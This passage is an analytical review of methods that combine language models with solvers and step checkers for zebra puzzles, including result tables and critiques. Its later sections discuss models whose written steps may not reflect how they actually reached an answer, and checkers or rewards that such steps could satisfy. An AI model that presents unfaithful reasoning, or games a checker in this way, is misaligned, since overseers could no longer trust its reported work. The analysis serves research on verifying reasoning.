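Berman, Ray and McKeown (2024), in *Solving Zebra Puzzles Using Constraint-Guided Multi-Agent Systems*, added a feedback loop. One language model splits the puzzle into parts, and another writes formulas for the solver Z3. The second model then reads Z3's result, including any error messages, and either revises its formulas or accepts the answer. GPT-4 alone solved 27 of 114 puzzles. With the loop, it solved up to about 72, an increase of 166%.

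The language model decides when to stop, so it can accept a wrong grid even when Z3 has made no mistake. In an example Berman and colleagues use to explain their grading, the solver's grid has cats in house 1 and fish in house 3, although one clue puts the fish directly to the left of the cats. The solver could not have returned this grid if it had received that clue correctly.

Skaisgiris and colleagues give the model less to write. The model makes one function call to set up the houses and attributes, then one for each clue, choosing from a fixed list of clue types. They instruct the model in the prompt not to solve the puzzle, which an exact-cover solver does instead. If the solver finds no solution or more than one, they show the model its calls again and ask it to change at least one.

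They compared this with Logic-LM and with Logic.py, in which the model describes the puzzle in a small Python-like language and gets errors back. These are the percentages of puzzles solved on ZebraLogic and on their own set of larger puzzles:

| Translating model | Logic-LM | Logic.py | Exact cover | Logic.py (larger puzzles) | Exact cover (larger puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 | 82.2 | 91.3 | 97.9 | 6.5 | 60.0 |
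| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 83.0 | 87.5 | 95.0 | 6.0 | 46.8 |
| Magistral Small | 67.9 | 90.5 | 88.3 | 9.8 | 53.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.6 | 93.5 | 84.7 | 36.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | no output | 86.5 | 39.4 | 11.5 | 60.3 |

According to the abstract, exact cover consistently outperforms recent methods of this kind, but on ZebraLogic, Logic.py did better with three of the five models. Exact cover did much better with all five on the larger puzzles.

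Some of the low ZebraLogic scores probably come from the token limit, which was 4,096 for ZebraLogic and 30,720 for the larger puzzles. With exact cover, gpt-oss-20b solved 33.5% of ZebraLogic's X-Large puzzles but 94.2% of the next size up, which had the higher limit. Larger puzzles are hardly easier to translate, so the model must often have run out of tokens on the X-Large ones.

Devstral Small 2 failed on 21 ZebraLogic puzzles. Eighteen failures happened in the translation, and the other three happened when the program converted the solver's correct grid back into the puzzle's words.

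One translation failure involves a two-house puzzle that lists a cat both as a pet and as an animal. One clue puts the pop fan directly to the left of "the person who has a cat". The model took this to mean the animal, but the puzzle meant the pet. Skaisgiris and colleagues write that the resulting constraints contradict each other. As printed, however, the constraints have exactly one solution, in which Arnold has the dog and the animal cat. That solution is wrong, because Eric has both in the correct grid, but a system that accepts any unique solution would have accepted it. The solver returned nothing in that run, so there must be some other reason for its failure.

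The feedback can also mislead the model. It shows that there are too many or too few solutions, but not which call is wrong, so the model could change a correct clue until one solution remains.

A correct translation guarantees a correct grid, as long as the program reads the solver's output properly. But the exact-cover solver returns the grid without an explanation. A program such as ZebraTutor could add a sound derivation, which would explain why the grid is right but not how the model or the solver worked.

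### A checker without the clues

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has the language model make the deductions and a program check them one at a time. The model writes a claim such as "DEDUCE: Alice, pet, Cat", and the program rejects it if the value is no longer among the cell's candidates, or if accepting it would leave another cell with none. Otherwise, the program removes the value from the other cells and fills any cell that has only one candidate left. A second version, SymStep+G, also gives the model a hint after each accepted claim, naming the open cell with the fewest candidates.

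As they describe it, the program starts with every value possible in every cell and compares each claim only with earlier ones, not with the clues. In the three-house puzzle, it would accept "Arnold is in house 1", which clue 1 forbids, and a model could enter any of the 216 possible grids without having a claim rejected. The checker therefore guarantees only that the steps are consistent with one another, and Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that an accepted claim need not follow from the clues.

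They tested Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, on 14 puzzles of their own and 35 from ZebraLogic:

| Method | Own puzzles solved (of 14) | ZebraLogic puzzles solved (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 2 | 0 |
| Reason first, then answer | 0 | 0 |
| Answer, then recheck | 5 | not tested |
| Logic-LM | 0 | not tested |
| SymStep | 12 | 28 |
| SymStep+G | 14 | 34 |

Fourteen puzzles is a small sample, but the gap between 14 and 0 is too large to be luck. The zeros are harder to believe, because the ZebraLogic puzzles in this sample have only two or three houses, and the smallest have only eight possible grids. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, even Llama-3.1-8B solved 39.4% of the Small puzzles.

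A parsing error is a more likely explanation. Usmanova and colleagues report that their parser missed answers in the longer replies of the larger Claude Sonnet, which also scored 0% on every baseline. Asking Haiku to reason first makes its replies longer too. SymStep doesn't depend on this parser, because its grid comes from the checker's record. Logic-LM's 0% is weak evidence about the method in general, since Logic-LM solved 83% of ZebraLogic with Qwen3-30B-Instruct.

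They found with an automated check that two of the puzzles they first included had two solutions each. They describe the check as entering the stored solution and confirming that no cell stays open. Without the clues, every puzzle would pass that test, so the check that found the two faulty puzzles must have used the clues in some way.

A further experiment, with three runs on each of six puzzles, suggests that hints helped Haiku more than reports of contradictions did. With hints but no reports, it solved the puzzle in all 18 runs. With reports but no hints, it solved 72%, and in the failed runs it stalled rather than reaching a contradiction. This seems to weaken the researchers' claim that models fail on such puzzles because unchecked errors accumulate.

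It is also unclear how much the hints revealed. In a printed transcript, one hint identifies the cat as Alice's only possible pet when the model has placed only colours. The transcript is abridged and may omit some claims about pets. If it omits none, that hint contained information from the clues or the solution.

The results indicate that Haiku can solve small puzzles when a program keeps the grid, fills in forced cells and suggests where to look next. They don't show that checking the steps is why it succeeded.

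### Checking a trace while the model writes it

A reasoning model's trace contains guesses and backtracking, so it doesn't fit a format of one claim per turn. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write freely. At regular intervals, the system starts a copy of the model to read the trace so far and list the facts that a program can check, while the original keeps writing. If the program finds a violation, the system deletes the text written since the copy started, inserts a message about the violation, and lets the model continue. If the model still breaks the rules after five corrections, the system outputs "No solution".

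Any answer the system returns has passed the checks, provided the copy read the trace correctly. In a maze task, the copy misread only 0.04% of the states. Puzzle traces are probably harder to read, because "milk is in house 2" may be an assumption the model is about to reject. The language model that translated ZebraLogic traces for ARBOR made far more mistakes.

On ZebraLogic's X-Large puzzles, the checks raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's accuracy from 69.8% to 90.6%, with only 3% more text. Skaisgiris and colleagues measured 6.5% for the same model working alone on puzzles of this size, but with one-eighth the token limit. Much of the advantage they found for translation over unaided reasoning may therefore come from the short limit. With translation, the model reached 88.5% on these puzzles, close to the 90.6% it reached with the checks.

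Bhat and colleagues also compared checking the trace as the model writes it with checking only the finished answer. On mazes, with the same checking programs and up to four attempts, the first method gave 97.9% accuracy and the second 88.8%, so catching mistakes early appears to help, at least on that task. But the checks cover only the facts that the copy extracts, so the sentences between those facts can still contain bad arguments.

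### Rewarding steps in training

SPRING, the method developed by Ali and colleagues, uses Z3 only in training, so the trained model solves new puzzles without a solver. In each attempt, the model writes formulas for the clues, then a series of English sentences and formal steps in alternation, and finally the grid. The reward is

*R* = *B* + (0.5 + 0.5*A*) × *P*,

where *A* is 1 for a correct grid and 0 otherwise, and

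*B* = 0.60*A* + 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format,

*P* = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradiction.

The "parsed" and "format" terms reward output that the program can read. The novelty term rewards valid steps that add to the earlier ones, the consistency term rewards steps compatible with the final grid, and the contradiction term penalises steps that conflict with the clues or earlier steps. The model receives *P* only if its formulas for the clues pass the solver's check.

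If each term runs from 0 to 1, a correct grid with ideal steps scores 1.55. A correct grid with no credit for its steps scores 0.85, while a wrong grid with ideal steps scores 0.60, so the final answer still matters most.

Ali and colleagues trained four models on 250 ZebraLogic puzzles and tested them on 700 others. They also trained versions with rewards only for readable output and a correct grid. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, using the better of two prompts for the untrained and outcome-only models:

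| Model | Untrained | Outcome reward only | SPRING without novelty | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.85 | 38.57 | 19.28 | 54.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 24.00 | 67.28 | 61.42 | 73.71 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 18.71 | 49.00 | 53.71 | 55.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.42 | 70.85 | 69.42 | 77.85 |

The abstract reports gains of up to 49.71 points over the untrained model and up to 15.43 over outcome reward alone. The 49.71-point gain was for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and outcome reward alone accounted for 43 of those points. The 15.43-point gain was for Qwen3-1.7B. For the other three models, rewarding the steps added six or seven points.

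Part of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the output limit of 8,192 tokens. The untrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking got 24% of the puzzles and 24% of the cells right. These matching scores suggest, as did its results with a 4,096-token limit, that most of its failures had no readable grid.

SPRING's rewards also affected how Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote. Its traces on solved puzzles averaged 22 sentences and formal steps combined, compared with 35 when the reward left out novelty. On failed puzzles, it wrote 0.5 contradictions per 100 steps instead of 6.8. Both comparisons are with versions of SPRING that had some rewards removed, so they don't show how its traces differ from those of the untrained or outcome-only model.

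The contradiction penalty worked badly without the novelty reward. When Ali and colleagues removed both, contradictions fell from 6.8 to 2.5 per 100 steps and accuracy rose from 61.42% to 66.14%. They suggest that a penalty without a reward for progress gives the model too little guidance.

Shorter traces could repeat less, but they could also leave out reasons. Writing "milk is in house 3" straight away counts as one novel step, and first explaining why the other two houses are impossible would not add to the count.

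Some of the trained model's traces look incomplete. On one puzzle with six houses and three attributes, it wrote eight valid formal steps and then the correct grid. Filling in such a grid takes 15 separate facts, five for each attribute. Unless the eight steps each combined several facts, the model worked out much of the grid without writing formal steps for it.

### A second model that writes to the solver

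The Bicameral Model, by Flamant and colleagues, divides the work between two small language models. One works on the puzzle while the other writes constraints for Z3, and they learn to exchange information during training. The solver's results are correct for the constraints it receives, so a misread clue causes the same problem as in Logic-LM. The system's ZebraLogic score jumped when its training covered more types of clue, which shows how much depends on translating clues into constraints correctly.

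A reader can inspect the constraints that the second model wrote for Z3 to solve, but they don't show how the first model interpreted the clues or used Z3's result.

### A model that already has the grid

Suppose a model works out the whole three-house grid while reading the clues, before it writes anything. In a pure translation system, that grid doesn't affect the answer, because the solver works only from the translated clues. The model doesn't write out its own deductions, so there is no written reasoning to judge as faithful or unfaithful.

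With SymStep, the model could enter two cells for each attribute and let the program fill in the third. All six claims would pass, but so would six claims from a wrong grid. With *interwhen*, every fact the copy extracted would be true, so a checking program given the clues would not interrupt.

SPRING would reward this model as highly as one that deduced the same steps in writing, because the solver would label them identically.

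A model trained with SPRING may work this way. Qwen3-4B-Thinking normally writes a long trace before its reply, and SPRING's prompt asks for the formal steps in the reply. If the trained model still wrote a trace first, it could have solved the puzzle there, before writing the first step that Z3 scored. Models need written steps to solve hard puzzles, but those steps could be in the unchecked trace.

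The accuracy gains don't establish whether the models use their steps, because none of these groups altered a step to see whether the model's later conclusions changed. Training could plausibly favour models that use their steps when puzzles are too large to solve in a single pass, since a model that builds on checked results would solve more of these puzzles than one that ignores them.

Two of the systems would make such tests fairly easy. *interwhen* already starts copies of the model partway through a trace. If an experimenter asked each copy to give the full grid immediately, the answers would show which cells the model could fill in before it had written them in the trace. In SymStep, the experimenter could replace an accepted claim with "milk is in house 1". A checker without the clues would accept the change, and the model's next claim about Eric would show whether it had used the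 altered step, provided that it didn't go back to the clues first.
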